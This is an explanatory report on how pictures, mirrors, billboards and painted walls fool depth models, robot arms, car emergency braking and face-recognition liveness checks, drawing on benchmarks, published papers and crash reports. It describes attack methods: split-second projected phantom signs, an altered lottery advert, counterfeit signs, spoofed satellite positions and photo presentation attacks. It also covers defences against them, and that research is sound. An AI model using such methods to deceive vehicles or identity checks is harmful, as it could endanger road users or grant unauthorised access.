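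Parallax is a weak depth cue for points straight ahead in the direction of travel, which matter most to a driver, because they barely move in the image whatever their distance. The calculation also assumes a still scene, so other moving vehicles complicate it. A screen showing video filmed from a moving car could imitate some of the expected motion.

Karim, Samin and colleagues (2026), in *Less Than Meets the Eye*, built a system that chooses a camera movement to help distinguish between a real scene, a flat display, a mirror and a pane of glass. Starting with one image and a depth network's estimate, it predicts how the image would change under each of these four explanations. It then picks the movement that best separates them and compares the predictions with a second photograph. If no available movement can separate the remaining explanations, the system gives no answer. In simulated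 scenes where this was the case, a version that could not withhold an answer gave a confident one 76.4% of the time.

On real photographs, where the choice was between a real scene and a flat display, one movement reduced the median error in surface distance by 31.5% across twelve depth networks. The researchers also estimated the display's position from its surroundings. This works for a poster on a wall but can misplace a panel that stands in front of the background, such as a roadside billboard. In their basic model, a scene behind clean glass moves exactly as it would through an open doorway, so detecting the glass requires another clue, such as a reflection.

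*Lidar* measures distance with laser light, and its most familiar form times the reflection. Light takes about 133 nanoseconds to reach a wall 20 metres away and return, and a road painted on the wall doesn't change that time. Lidar also works on blank surfaces where stereo matching fails. However, *Stereo Anywhere* (Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the material of mirrors and glass prevents reliable measurements.

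Lidar can show that a billboard is a flat panel at the roadside, but this helps only if the rest of the software uses the measurement. One car has braked for a billboard even though it had lidar.

### How 3D-Mirage tests depth models on street art

Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, collected 468 photographs of pictures designed to look three-dimensional, such as chalk drawings of holes in the pavement, murals and large adverts. About 80% show outdoor scenes, and about 40% include real objects or people on or near the illusion. The researchers outlined each illusion by hand, excluding any real object inside the outline. They also made four random crops of each photograph, which gave 1,872 pairs of a full view and a crop.

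The crops imitate a camera that captures only part of a scene. In one example, a depth model correctly treated a patterned stretch of road as flat when given the whole street, but predicted large obstacles when given only the patterned area. Across the models whose paired results Nguyen and colleagues plotted, the false relief was generally stronger in the crops.

The benchmark has no measured distances. It relies instead on the fact that the surfaces are flat or nearly flat, and checks the model's depth map for curvature inside the outline. Readings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 along a row rise in equal steps, so the change from one step to the next is zero. Readings of 1, 2, 5 and 4 have steps of 1, 3 and −1, so the changes are 2 and −4. After stretching the depths inside the outline to a common range, the researchers calculate these changes and add up the largest 10% of them. If *a* is the total for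 the full view and *b* the total for the same area in the crop, the Deviation Composite Score (DCS) is

DCS = √(ā² + b̄²) + average of √(a² + b²)

where ā and b̄ are averages over all the pairs. If every pair had a = 300 and b = 400, each term would be 500 and the DCS would be 1,000. A lower score means less false relief.

The Confusion Composite Score (CCS) measures how much the result depends on context. For each pair, the researchers drop the smallest tenth of the changes in each view, average the rest, and divide the difference between the two averages by √2. The CCS is the absolute value of the mean of these scaled differences across pairs, plus the mean of their absolute values. A model that predicted the same false hole in both views would have a high DCS but a CCS of zero.

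Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the DCS responds to the illusion by using an AI image editor to replace the deceptive artwork in four scenes with an ordinary surface. The original images scored about 861 and the edited ones about 54. Adding noise to the edited images raised their score to 65 at most. The sixteenfold gap comes from only 16 crops of four scenes, and the editor may have removed busy texture along with the illusion. Flat abstract murals with equally strong lines and colours would have been a better control.

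The researchers tested 17 versions of published depth models.

| Models | DCS | CCS (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything, three sizes | 460–495 | 6.0–6.8 |
| ZoeDepth, Depth Pro and MiDaS | 589–670 | 9.2–16.0 |
| Depth Anything V2 for indoor scenes, three sizes | 707–840 | 23–29 |
| Depth Anything V2, three sizes | 881–1,007 | 13.6–15.1 |
| Depth Anything V2 for outdoor scenes, three sizes | 1,085–1,439 | 39–62 |
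| Marigold and DepthFM | 1,427–2,083 | 47–101 |

The newer Depth Anything V2 scored about twice as badly as its predecessor. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this largely to its sharper output, which gives a false hole crisper edges. The versions for outdoor scenes, the obvious choice for a car, did worse than the indoor ones. The medium-sized outdoor version often filled the illusion with a patch of constant depth, as if something were standing upright in the road.

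The DCS can miss errors that matter for vehicles. Because the method stretches the depths to a common range, the score doesn't distinguish a false hole 10 centimetres deep from one 10 metres deep. It also detects bumps and hollows better than a wrong slope. Many of the models output inverse depth, 1/Z, which changes evenly across the image for any flat surface, including a road running into the distance. A model that mistook the painted wall for an open road could therefore make a very dangerous error and still receive a low, and so good, DCS. For models that output Z itself, even a correct estimate of a flat road changes unevenly across the image, so comparisons between the two kinds of model need some caution.

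### What retraining gains and costs

Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the largest general version of Depth Anything V2. They kept one copy unchanged and added about 4 million trainable parameters to another. Inside each illusion, training penalised curvature and departures from simple surfaces fitted to the area just outside it. Everywhere else, training penalised differences from the unchanged copy. They trained on 421 scenes and tested on 47 others. The DCS fell from 994.6 to 58.6 and the CCS fell by 87%. The retrained model runs as fast as the original.

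Accuracy on DA-2K, a test of which of two points is nearer, was slightly lower with the flattening penalties (96.1%) than without them (97.1%), and the error on KITTI, a set of driving scenes, was almost the same. Removing the penalty for differences from the original lowered the DCS further, to 42.8, but DA-2K accuracy dropped to 94.0% and the flattening spread to real objects.

A simpler approach, retraining the whole image-processing part of the model, produced the best DCS, 27.9. But the retrained model's accuracy on DA-2K, a test of ordinary depth, was 58.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A model that reported every scene as flat would get a perfect DCS, so the score means little without tests like DA-2K.

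The researchers didn't test potholes, kerbs or speed bumps. This is a serious gap because a chalk drawing of a hole and a real hole can look alike from a car. A model that has learned to predict a flat surface for the drawing may do the same for the hole, and a one-point loss on a general test wouldn't necessarily reveal that error. The retrained model also failed on some illusions, including a prominent painted cube and a distant photorealistic scene.

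### Why stereo copes with prints but not mirrors

*3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares single-image models with stereo methods on a wider range of illusions. The dataset has five kinds: paintings on walls or floors, pictures on paper, videos on screens, holograms and mirrors. It covers nearly 3,000 scenes, with 178,912 frames for training and 617 for testing.

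Most of the training frames come from web videos, which have no measured depth. The researchers first estimated depth with Depth Anything V2 and found the results completely wrong inside the illusions. Annotators therefore marked each illusion and a neighbouring area on the same surface. The researchers fitted a plane to the neighbouring area, extended it across the illusion and used it to create the view from a second camera. Mirror videos were hard to find, so the researchers generated 234 with AI video models.

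The test frames are real photographs of 72 scenes, with distances measured by a lidar-based depth camera. They include only paintings, printed pictures and screens. The researchers used Booster, an existing dataset of reflective and transparent objects, for mirrors and glass. The table gives the percentage of pixels with a disparity error of more than 2 pixels.

| Method | Input | Paintings, prints and screens | Booster, transparent areas | Booster, other areas |
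|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | One image | 61.5% | 78.0% | 47.3% |
| Depth Pro, aligned | One image | 45.0% | 64.3% | 53.3% |
| VGGT | Several images | 53.3% | 72.2% | 32.3% |
| RAFT-Stereo | Stereo pair | 24.3% | 67.8% | 13.1% |
| Yao and colleagues' combined method | Stereo pair | 26.7% | 56.8% | 10.1% |

RAFT-Stereo did much better on pictures than the single-image models. Only 3.0% of its pixels were wrong by more than 5 pixels, compared with 30.6% for Depth Anything V2. Having several images was not enough by itself. VGGT, a large model that reconstructs scenes from multiple views, did little better than the single-image models. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards the cues within each image, which can outweigh the geometry between the images.

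Pictures mislead depth models only some of the time. Using photographs from the same dataset, Karim and colleagues found that, across twelve networks, a network's typical error was larger inside the picture or screen than outside it on 33.4% of the images. This measure is rough because it includes any difference, however small, and the illusion may not have caused the larger error.

Stereo cameras can measure the distance to a printed picture because both cameras see each dot of ink at the same point on the paper. The same is true of an ordinary screen, where each lit pixel has a fixed position. With a mirror, however, each camera sees the reflection at a different point on the glass. If a mirror is 2 metres from the cameras in the earlier example and reflects an object 3 metres in front of the mirror, the light travels 5 metres. The disparity is then 120/5 = 24 pixels, instead of the 60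 pixels expected for a surface 2 metres away. The 5-metre measurement is correct for the reflection, but a robot that relied on it would drive into the mirror.

Single-image models may have an advantage here, because a frame on a wall suggests a mirror. Bartolomei and colleagues say these models handle mirrors and glass better than stereo does. Yao and colleagues' results only partly support this. On Booster's transparent areas, Depth Anything V2 had a smaller average disparity error than RAFT-Stereo (7.2 pixels compared with 9.6), but more of its pixels were wrong. Karim and colleagues found that their twelve networks placed the nearest surface behind the glass on 36.9% of frames from Mirror3D, a set of indoor scenes with mirrors.

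Bartolomei and colleagues combined stereo matching with single-image depth estimation and photographed 26 scenes with perspective illusions to see which one their system would follow. One of its rules discards stereo matches that lie farther away than a confident single-image estimate. This helps with a mirror, which stereo places too far away. It does no harm with a road painted on a wall, because stereo correctly places the wall nearer than the single-image estimate does. The nearer estimate is right in both cases, but always trusting it wouldn't be a good rule for a car's brakes, because a chalk drawing of a boulder can make a single-image model estimate that something is nearer than the road.

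To help decide which depth estimate to trust in each area, Yao and colleagues' combined method asks a vision-language model whether the scene contains mirrors, glass or similar objects. The method reduced errors on transparent surfaces from 67.8% to 56.8% of their area, but it was slightly worse than RAFT-Stereo on pictures.

The retrained model from 3D-Mirage was nearly as accurate as stereo on these pictures, without a second camera. Nguyen and colleagues report that 26.7% of its pixels were wrong by more than 2 pixels, though they measured this after aligning its output with the known distances. The model had not trained on this dataset, so it had learned something general about how pictures on surfaces look. But it still relied on visible clues, such as edges and surroundings, so a painting that hid them could mislead it again.

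### Robots and a picture of detergent

In *PointVLA*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a robot acts on such an image. They used *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Two robot arms had to pick up laundry detergent from a conveyor belt and pack it in a box. The researchers replaced the detergent with a photograph of it on a screen lying on the belt. The screen was easy to recognise from the side, but to the camera above the belt, the photograph looked much like the real detergent.

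The models OpenVLA and DexVLA, which used only flat images, reached for the picture of detergent on the screen. DexVLA did so repeatedly, because each failed grasp left the image unchanged and the model produced the same movement again. PointVLA, a version of DexVLA that also takes 3D points from a depth camera, didn't reach for the screen because the points showed nothing where the detergent should have been.

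Li and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran, so their test shows that the failure happens but not how often. A robot could also ignore the picture because it rarely reached for anything. PointVLA's results with real detergent make that explanation less likely. In 11 attempts at the five-step packing task, it completed an average of 2.36 steps, compared with 1.72 for DexVLA. Detergent is also bulky, so its absence is obvious in the 3D points. An envelope or a bank card would differ much less in depth from its picture, and a depth camera might not be accurate enough to detect the difference.

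A second test suggests that the flat-image models relied on distances from their training. The researchers had trained the robots to pick up bread from a layer of foam 3 millimetres thick, then replaced the foam with a layer 52 millimetres thick. The models without 3D points pushed down into the bread, trying to grasp it at its old height, while PointVLA adjusted and picked it up.

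## Cars that react to adverts, projections and painted scenes

A car that brakes hard for a photograph of a van can cause a crash, and so can a car that mistakes a painted road for a real one and fails to brake. *Automatic emergency braking* (AEB) applies the brakes without the driver when software predicts a collision. Engineers have to limit both needless stops and missed obstacles, but many settings that reduce one increase the other.

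### From detection to braking

A detector first searches each camera frame for vehicles, people and signs. The software then usually waits for a detection to persist over several frames, compares it with data from any other sensors, and brakes if it predicts that the car will hit the object. Makers rarely publish their settings, but invented numbers can show the trade-offs.

The detector sorts what it finds into broad classes. According to Stockholm University's *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024), which draws on video recordings of self-driving cars, such systems treat every human-shaped blob as a pedestrian. How sure the system should be before it brakes depends on the cost of each error. If p is the chance that the object is real, M the cost of hitting it and F the cost of stopping for nothing, braking costs less on average when

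p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F/(F + M)

If a collision would be 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability that the object is real exceeds 1%. Among objects right at that threshold, it would stop for 99 false ones for every real one, which few drivers would tolerate. The detector's confidence score is not the same as this probability, so engineers have to find a workable threshold by testing. The best threshold also depends on the traffic, since a needless stop is far more dangerous with a lorry close behind. A reader of The Autopian, a motoring site, asked how hard braking could be justified when the car apparently didn't check what was behind it.

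Requiring several detections in a row removes brief errors. If a detector wrongly reports a vehicle in 10% of frames, at random, it will do so in three consecutive frames only once in a thousand times. But a detector that finds a real pedestrian in 90% of frames will do so in three consecutive frames only 73% of the time, and in ten only 35%. A looser rule, such as requiring detections in at least seven of ten frames, accepts the real pedestrian about 99% of the time and still rejects nearly all random errors.

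Such rules do little about a poster, because it's still there in the next frame. An engineer on the electronics forum EEVblog recalled a similar problem with a test bus. As the road dried, it formed a pattern of horizontal lines that the vision system took for a stopped car. Because the pattern stayed consistent from frame to frame, the bus braked as hard as it could.

A car can also compare its camera's results with those from radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves. Radar gets strong echoes from metal, including bridges and crash barriers, and weaker ones from people. Suppose a camera misses 5% of obstacles and radar misses 10%, independently of each other. A car that brakes only when both report an obstacle will miss 14.5% of them. If it brakes when either reports one, it will miss only 0.5%, but it will also stop needlessly whenever either sensor gives a false alarm.

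The software also has to predict where the object will be when the car gets there, and the prediction depends on how the object is labelled. A bus in the next lane will probably stay in its lane, but a pedestrian at the roadside may step out. A pedestrian 2 metres from the car's path who starts walking at 1.4 metres per second would reach it in about 1.4 seconds, and in that time a car at 50 km/h travels about 20 metres. If the software treats everyone at the roadside as about to step out, the car will stop constantly in a busy street, but if it waits until they start walking, the car may not have room to stop.

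The car keeps moving during each check. The table uses an assumed checking time of 0.42 seconds, the display time that reliably triggered a Tesla in a 2020 experiment, and assumed braking of 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Speed | Distance covered while checking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 6 metres | 12 metres | 18 metres |
| 77 km/h | 9 metres | 29 metres | 38 metres |
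| 130 km/h | 15 metres | 82 metres | 97 metres |

A car can brake gently at first, which gives the software time to correct a mistake but leaves the car going faster if the obstacle is real. Full braking is riskier for the driver behind. If two cars travel at 77 km/h and brake equally hard, the second needs a gap at least as long as the distance it covers before its driver reacts, which is 32 metres for a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. A driver following one second behind, with a gap of 21 metres, would hit the car in front.

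Drivers can often cancel a needless stop by pressing the accelerator. *我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025), an article on the Chinese-language news site Wenxuecity, describes a professional tester who expected a car to misjudge a sign and already had a foot on the accelerator. The tester pressed it as soon as the car braked, which may have prevented a rear-end crash, but few ordinary drivers would be that ready.

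### Vans on an overhead billboard

A video that circulated in May 2024 shows a Li Auto L9, a large Chinese SUV, making a needless stop on an expressway in Hubei province as it approached an overhead billboard with pictures of vans on it. The car braked from 77 km/h, according to Carscoops, and another car ran into the back of it.

The owner said that the airbags went off and that he had slight injuries to his hand and face, according to 海峡都市报 (2024), a newspaper in Fujian province. The newspaper also reported that traffic police held him fully responsible for the crash. CarExpert, however, says no injuries were reported. It also says the owner wanted 20,000 yuan in compensation from the company.

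Li Auto accepted that its software was at fault for mistaking a picture of a truck for a real truck parked ahead, and promised a software update (Wu, 2024, *Smart Driving Error Led to Rear-End Shunt, China’s Li Auto Says*).

Press accounts differ on whether the car had lidar. CarExpert attributes the error to the car's lidar, while Carscoops and The Autopian say the crash happened despite lidar. But Li Auto's customer service told 海峡都市报 that the car was an L9 Pro, which detects obstacles with cameras and millimetre-wave radar. The paper also lists ten cameras and twelve ultrasonic sensors for the model, but no lidar. Li Auto's description of this version is better evidence than a general description of the L9, so the crash probably doesn't show that a car with lidar can mistake a billboard for a van.

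The radar may even have made the error more likely. A billboard and its supports are solid objects that reflect radar. If the radar measured their height poorly, the echo would have seemed to confirm that something was blocking the road.

An engineer who works on automated driving told 海峡都市报 that such errors were fairly common, and that checking the height at which an object seems to touch the ground could rule some of them out. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, mounted 1.5 metres above a flat road, the wheels of a real van 60 metres ahead appear 25 pixels below the horizon. If a billboard at the same distance shows a van and has its lower edge 6 metres above the road, the picture starts 75 pixels above the horizon. The software could reject the pictured van because nothing standing on a flat road can have its base above the horizon.

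Hills make this harder. If the road ahead climbs at 5%, a real van 60 metres away is 3 metres higher, and its wheels appear 25 pixels above the horizon. A rule that rejects every object above the horizon would miss the van. Allowing objects up to 50 pixels above the horizon would keep it, but the software would then reject the billboard only within 90 metres. At 77 km/h, that is still early enough for the car to avoid braking for the billboard.

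The same newspaper reported an earlier, similar case involving Li Auto. In May 2023, an L7 on an ordinary main road made an emergency stop for a billboard showing Su Bingtian, a Chinese sprinter. A height check like the one the engineer described would help less with a life-sized figure on a panel at ground level.

### Faces and actors on buses

In September 2020, a Tesla in Sydney reportedly kept stopping for a bus with a picture of the radio presenter Ben Fordham on it. EFTM's *Ben Fordham can stop Tesla traffic all over town* (2020) relies on a tweet claiming that the car's Autopilot software mistook the picture for a pedestrian about to step out from behind the bus. B&T's *Tesla Autopilot Amusingly Confuses Ben Fordham’s Bus Poster Ad As Real Pedestrian* adds remarks from Fordham's own show, in which he repeated the story second-hand. If the tweet is right, the car stopped as much because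 it predicted that Fordham would step into the road as because it mistook his picture for a person.

John McDermid, a professor of software engineering at the University of York, described a more serious stop in early 2026. A driverless vehicle made an emergency stop because its software mistook life-sized pictures of actors on the side of a bus for people in the road, according to DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians*, which summarises a Telegraph report. The bus was advertising *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.* McDermid said people could easily tell it was an advert, but "to an AI, it was human beings". DM News says no injuries were reported.

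Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* says that McDermid was speaking at the Science Media Centre in London, which arranges press briefings by scientists. The centre's *Driverless taxis coming to London* lists him as a speaker at a briefing held on the day of an announcement about Waymo's planned London pilot, but doesn't mention the bus. The timing may explain why Waymo's name became attached to the story. Despite its headline, Guessing Headlights acknowledges that McDermid didn't name Waymo or say when the stop happened. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying the Express, places the stop on a London street, a detail missing from the other two accounts.

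The film came out in 2015, and bus adverts usually appear around a film's release, so the vehicle may have been an early prototype. If so, the story is weak evidence about the driverless taxis of 2026. McDermid's broader warning, that an unexpected stop can surprise human drivers behind, doesn't depend on the date.

### False road signs

Measuring distance is less useful against a false road sign, because real signs are flat too and a car should obey them whether or not it predicts a collision. In April 2021, Andy Weedman shared a video of his Tesla Model 3 slowing from 35 mph (56 km/h) to a stop on a road with no stop sign. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* reports that the car had done this several times before he noticed a large stop sign printed on a nearby billboard.

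This is stronger evidence than the Sydney tweet because the error recurred at the same place and Weedman filmed it. Lidar could have shown that the sign was on a large panel rather than a post. A map of known signs could also have shown that there was no junction there. But a car that ignored every sign missing from its map would also ignore temporary signs at roadworks. According to Futurism, the motoring site Jalopnik also warned that teaching a Tesla to ignore signs on billboards could make it miss real ones.

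Researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel had already produced such errors deliberately. They used the term *phantom* for a depthless image that a car treats as a real object. In one test, they projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove a Tesla Model X towards it with cruise control set at 18 mph (29 km/h). The dashboard displayed a pedestrian, and the car braked to 14 mph (23 km/h).

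In another test, the researchers put a 42-inch television in the middle of a closed road on their campus to imitate a digital billboard. It played a McDonald's advert with a stop sign inserted for half a second. A Model X with the newer HW3 computer, driving on Autopilot, stopped in the road. The inserted image was probably the cause, because the dashboard showed a stop sign, although the television was also an obstacle.

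The researchers also measured how long a sign had to appear for the car to detect it. They projected videos onto a white screen 2 metres in front of the car. In each second of a video, a stop sign appeared for a fixed number of the projector's 24 frames, starting at a different point each time. The Tesla detected every sign that lasted longer than about 0.42 seconds, or ten frames. The sign appeared at most 14 times at each of these longer durations, so the result shows that the car was very susceptible but doesn't establish a precise rate. Schneier adds in *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* that a Mobileye device, which only alerts the driver, responded to an image that lasted an eighth of a second.

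Commenters on Schneier's blog disagreed about whether cars should ignore very brief images. One objected that rain, motion blur or another vehicle might hide a real hazard in all but a frame or two. The experiment suggests that an attacker could also get around such a rule by showing the image for longer. A car at 77 km/h travels about 11 metres in each extra half second it waits before reacting.

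The Model X had forward radar and ultrasonic sensors, but neither could have detected a solid pedestrian because there was only light on the road. The researchers concluded that such cars act on the camera alone when ignoring it might mean hitting someone. If so, the software treated an obstacle as real when any one sensor detected it. This rule misses the fewest obstacles but causes the most needless stops.

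### A lottery advert read as a speed limit

This kind of error can happen without digital billboards. Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) tested the Mobileye 630 PRO in *bAdvertisement*. It is a windscreen camera with a small display that warns the driver. The device doesn't steer or brake.

The researchers first projected road signs onto a screen and drove a Renault Captur towards it at about 25 km/h. The device recognised all the signs, including ones in colours that no real sign uses. It also recognised signs projected onto the leaves of a tree. The researchers concluded that it identified signs by their shape, regardless of colour or surroundings.

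The researchers then printed a lottery advert whose winning numbers were in circles, much like European speed limits. They changed a 35 to a 30, because the device didn't recognise 35 km/h signs, and stuck the advert on the back of a car to imitate an advert on a bus. As the Renault followed in a closed car park, the device reported a limit of 30 km/h and, in a second demonstration, 50 km/h. The number 50 was in the original advert, so the device could have made that error without an attacker.

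Nassi and colleagues warn that such adverts could cause traffic jams or speeding, though this would require a car that changes its speed automatically in response to signs, or a driver who trusts the display. They also point out that mistaking a person on a bus advert for a pedestrian may not matter, since the car should stop for either a pedestrian or a bus. This is true of a bus directly ahead, but not of one in the next lane, where the label determines whether the software predicts that someone will step into the road.

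Their proposed remedies include lidar, codes on genuine signs that a car could check, and a shared database of sign locations. Each has a weakness. For instance, someone could put up a solid counterfeit sign, or feed the car a false satellite position so that it checked a sign against the wrong location.

### How the GhostBusters check works

The Ben-Gurion team that studied phantoms developed GhostBusters, a check that uses only the camera. After a detector finds a road sign, four small neural networks examine different clues.

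- The context network receives the area around the sign, with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network looks at the colours and texture of the sign, which may include bricks or leaves if somebody has projected it.
- The light network looks for unusual brightness, because a projected sign often emits more light than a real one reflects.
- The depth network uses motion parallax between frames to judge whether the scene is flat.

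A fifth network decides whether the sign is real by combining the other four networks' internal results, not just their yes-or-no answers. If one clue is misleading, the others may correct it. At least one of the four gave a different answer from the rest on 90% of the samples.

The researchers filmed real signs while driving through city streets at night, then filmed signs projected onto nine kinds of surface as they drove past. They trained the networks on 80% of the images and tested them on the remaining 5,108. Without rejecting any real signs, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms, while a single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. Adding GhostBusters to seven road-sign detectors cut the average success rate of phantom attacks from about 90% to below 1%. Each sign took 1.2 milliseconds to check on a desktop graphics card.

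The researchers chose the threshold that gave zero false alarms on their own images, so the rate could be higher on new ones. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs and been independent tests, zero errors would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 in 10,000. The actual limit is higher, since many of the images were phantoms and neighbouring video frames can show the same sign. A low rate would still matter because cars pass many signs, and wrongly rejecting one stop sign could be much worse than obeying one phantom.

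The training and test images also came from the same collection of drives, so the test doesn't show how well the check would work in another city, with another camera or by day. The researchers tested it against eight attack methods that assumed the attacker knew exactly how the networks worked. The four networks combined were much more accurate than any one alone, but the altered images came from the same dataset.

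The collection had no printed billboards or pictures of pedestrians. Weedman's stop sign would probably have been harder to reject than a projection, because it was printed on a smooth surface and reflected daylight normally. The light and surface networks might have found nothing odd, leaving the surroundings and motion as the main clues. The context network could well have rejected the lottery number in the later print-advert study, since few real speed limits appear in a row of coloured circles.

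### A road painted on a wall

A picture can also hide an obstacle. In June 2024, a commenter on The Autopian's article about the Li Auto crash asked what would happen if someone painted a tunnel on a rock, as in the Road Runner cartoons. Nine months later, Mark Rober, an American engineer who makes science videos, tried something similar.

Rober put up a foam wall painted to match the road behind it and drove a Tesla Model Y toward it at about 40 mph (64 km/h). The Tesla went through the wall, but a Lexus that used lidar made by Luminar stopped in front of it.

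Tesla supporters objected that Rober had used Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance software, rather than the more capable Full Self-Driving. They also questioned when Autopilot was on, because the footage showed it switching off just before the impact. The first objection limits what the test shows about Tesla's best software. The second is weaker. At 64 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared must start braking at least 1.1 seconds before it would reach the wall. If Autopilot was on until the last fraction of a second, it was already too late to stop when it switched off. Tesla's automatic emergency braking, which is meant to work with or without Autopilot, didn't stop the car either.

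Critics also pointed out that Luminar had an interest in the result, which is a good reason to want an independent repeat. Another video maker, Kyle Paul, soon tried one with Full Self-Driving on. His Model Y, which had Tesla's older HW3 computer, didn't slow for his painted wall, so he had to brake. A Cybertruck with a newer computer and software detected the wall and stopped.

The two vehicles had different cameras, computers and software, so the repeat can't establish which difference mattered. The Cybertruck's stop shows that a car without lidar can sometimes detect such a wall, perhaps through motion parallax. But each demonstration had only a few runs, and one successful stop isn't enough to estimate how often the Cybertruck would stop again.

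### Cameras alone or with other sensors

The 2020 phantom experiments don't show how a new Tesla would respond to the same images. Tesla began building cars without forward radar in 2021, and later changed their cameras, computers and software.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in August 2025 that lidar and radar make a car less safe because the software has to decide which sensor to trust when they disagree. The older Model X offers some support for this, since its radar didn't prevent it from braking for a projected pedestrian. Paul's Cybertruck is better evidence for cameras alone, because it handled the scene that had seemed to require lidar. But disagreement between sensors can be useful. If the camera shows a clear road and the lidar detects a wall, the car should slow down, and a car without lidar wouldn't have that warning.

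The strongest practical argument for lidar is its longer range on dark roads, more than its ability to cope with painted scenes. Li Auto's chief executive says trucks with broken tail lights sometimes park on main roads in China at night, according to Moomoo's *Tesla Would Use LiDAR If Elon Musk Ever Drove on China's Highways*. He says that cameras have a range of slightly more than 100 metres in the dark, compared with 200 for lidar, and that lidar allows his company's automatic emergency braking to work at 130 km/h.

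He sells cars with lidar, but the arithmetic broadly supports his claim. At 130 km/h, a car that spends 0.42 seconds checking and then brakes hard on a dry road travels 97 metres before it stops, which is almost all of the camera's range. On a wet road, braking at 5 metres per second squared, it would need about 146 metres. The comparison depends on his figure for the camera's range, which better headlights or more sensitive cameras could increase.

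A crash in Anhui province on 29 March 2025 shows how little time a late warning can leave. A Xiaomi SU7 was driving itself at 116 km/h under driver supervision when it approached concrete barriers at roadworks. Wenxuecity reports that, according to Xiaomi's data, the car warned of an obstacle and the driver took over a second later. The car hit the concrete at 97 km/h two to four seconds after the warning, and three people died. It would have travelled roughly 60 to 120 metres in that time. Full braking from 116 km/h takes 65 metres, so braking fully at the warning might have stopped the car in time or made it hit the barrier much more slowly.

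The driver's father asked publicly why AEB hadn't activated. The police had not published their findings when Wenxuecity's article appeared in April. The car was the standard SU7, which has no lidar, but that alone doesn't show that lidar would have prevented the crash, because the software would still have had to brake for the barriers.

According to Guessing Headlights, Waymo, whose driverless taxis use lidar and radar as well as cameras, says its vehicles are safer per mile than human drivers. The claim covers the whole service, including its maps and the roads it uses, so it doesn't show how much lidar contributes. More recently, the company temporarily stopped using motorways across the United States after a spate of incidents (Robinson, 2026, *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*). The suspension would support Musk's argument only if conflicts between sensors had caused those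 incidents.

US regulators have investigated needless braking without settling the dispute. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)'s *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) lists 69 complaint reports for an investigation that ran from September 2023 to 18 December 2024. The agency opened a further investigation the day that one closed. At least 31 of the 44 reports NHTSA lists for it were also in the earlier file, so adding the two totals would count many complaints twice. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) lists another 106 reports for an investigation that began on 17 January 2025. The lists identify complaints only by number, so they don't show how often a picture causes needless braking or whether cars with more sensors do it less.

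Needless stops can also lead drivers to turn off automatic braking, so the car won't brake for a real obstacle later. One reader of The Autopian described a car that braked hard at the middle of the same bridge every time, once at 45 mph in the rain with another car behind. The reader switched the system to warnings only, despite knowing that automatic braking might one day save their life. They probably gave up a substantial benefit. CarExpert cites a 2022 US study in which vehicles with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were 49% more likely to avoid a crash.

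## Face recognition and the check for a live person

Unlike a car that brakes for a pedestrian, a phone that unlocks for its owner has to recognise one particular person. It does this by *face matching*, which compares the face in the camera image with a stored picture. It should also use a liveness check to establish that the person is there. *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* (Grother, 2025) lists the two tasks as separate benchmarks at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, under the labels "same person or not?" and "subversive photo?"

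A photograph of the owner passes the matching test because it shows the owner. Better matching therefore doesn't keep photographs out, and it may let in slightly more of them. Suppose the matching software recognises the owner in 95% of photographs, and the liveness check misses 10% of photographs, independently of the matching. Then 9.5% of attempts with a photograph succeed. If the maker raises the recognition rate to 99.9%, almost 10% succeed. If the maker instead improves the liveness check so that it misses only 1% of photographs, about 1% succeed.

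A liveness check cannot catch a wrongful match between two living people. If an airport system matches a traveller with a stranger on a watchlist, the check correctly passes the traveller, who is alive and standing at the gate. Sharper images, better matching or a higher similarity threshold might prevent the error. The Ningbo system may have made this error as well as accepting a picture.

In a *presentation attack*, someone shows a face recognition camera a photograph, screen or mask in place of a live face. The international standard, ISO/IEC 30107, limits the term to presentations made "in a fashion intended to interfere with system policy". A face on a bus advert doesn't qualify, because nobody meant to deceive the camera. The distinction matters for testing because an attacker can choose a good photograph, watch what happens and try again, which makes attacks harder to detect than accidental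 cases like the advert.

### How liveness checks work

To check for a live person, some apps may ask the user to blink or turn their head, then look for that movement in the video. A printed photograph can't produce the movement, but a recording or an animated face might if the attacker knows or can guess the request. Apps can also change the colour of the phone's screen and look for the matching change in the light on the user's face. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) describes both methods in online identity checks, where attackers work in private and can easily repeat their attempts.

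*Passive* checks need no action from the user and rely on the picture alone. Printed photographs can have visible dots, odd colours or glare. A screen's pixel grid can interfere with the camera's and produce wavy bands called moiré patterns. The edge of the paper or the fingers holding it may also be in view. Developers usually train a neural network on examples of live faces and attacks, and it learns which of these clues separate the two.

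Extra sensors make flat pictures much easier to catch. Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*, written for the British consumer organisation Which?, explains that Apple's Face ID projects thousands of invisible dots onto the face to map its depth. The geometry is the same as with stereo cameras, with a projector replacing one of them. Near-infrared cameras also help, because an ordinary phone or tablet screen gives off little infrared light, so a picture shown on it looks dark in their images. A solid mask passes the depth test, so a check may still need to examine the material.

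### Why a street camera can use so few of them

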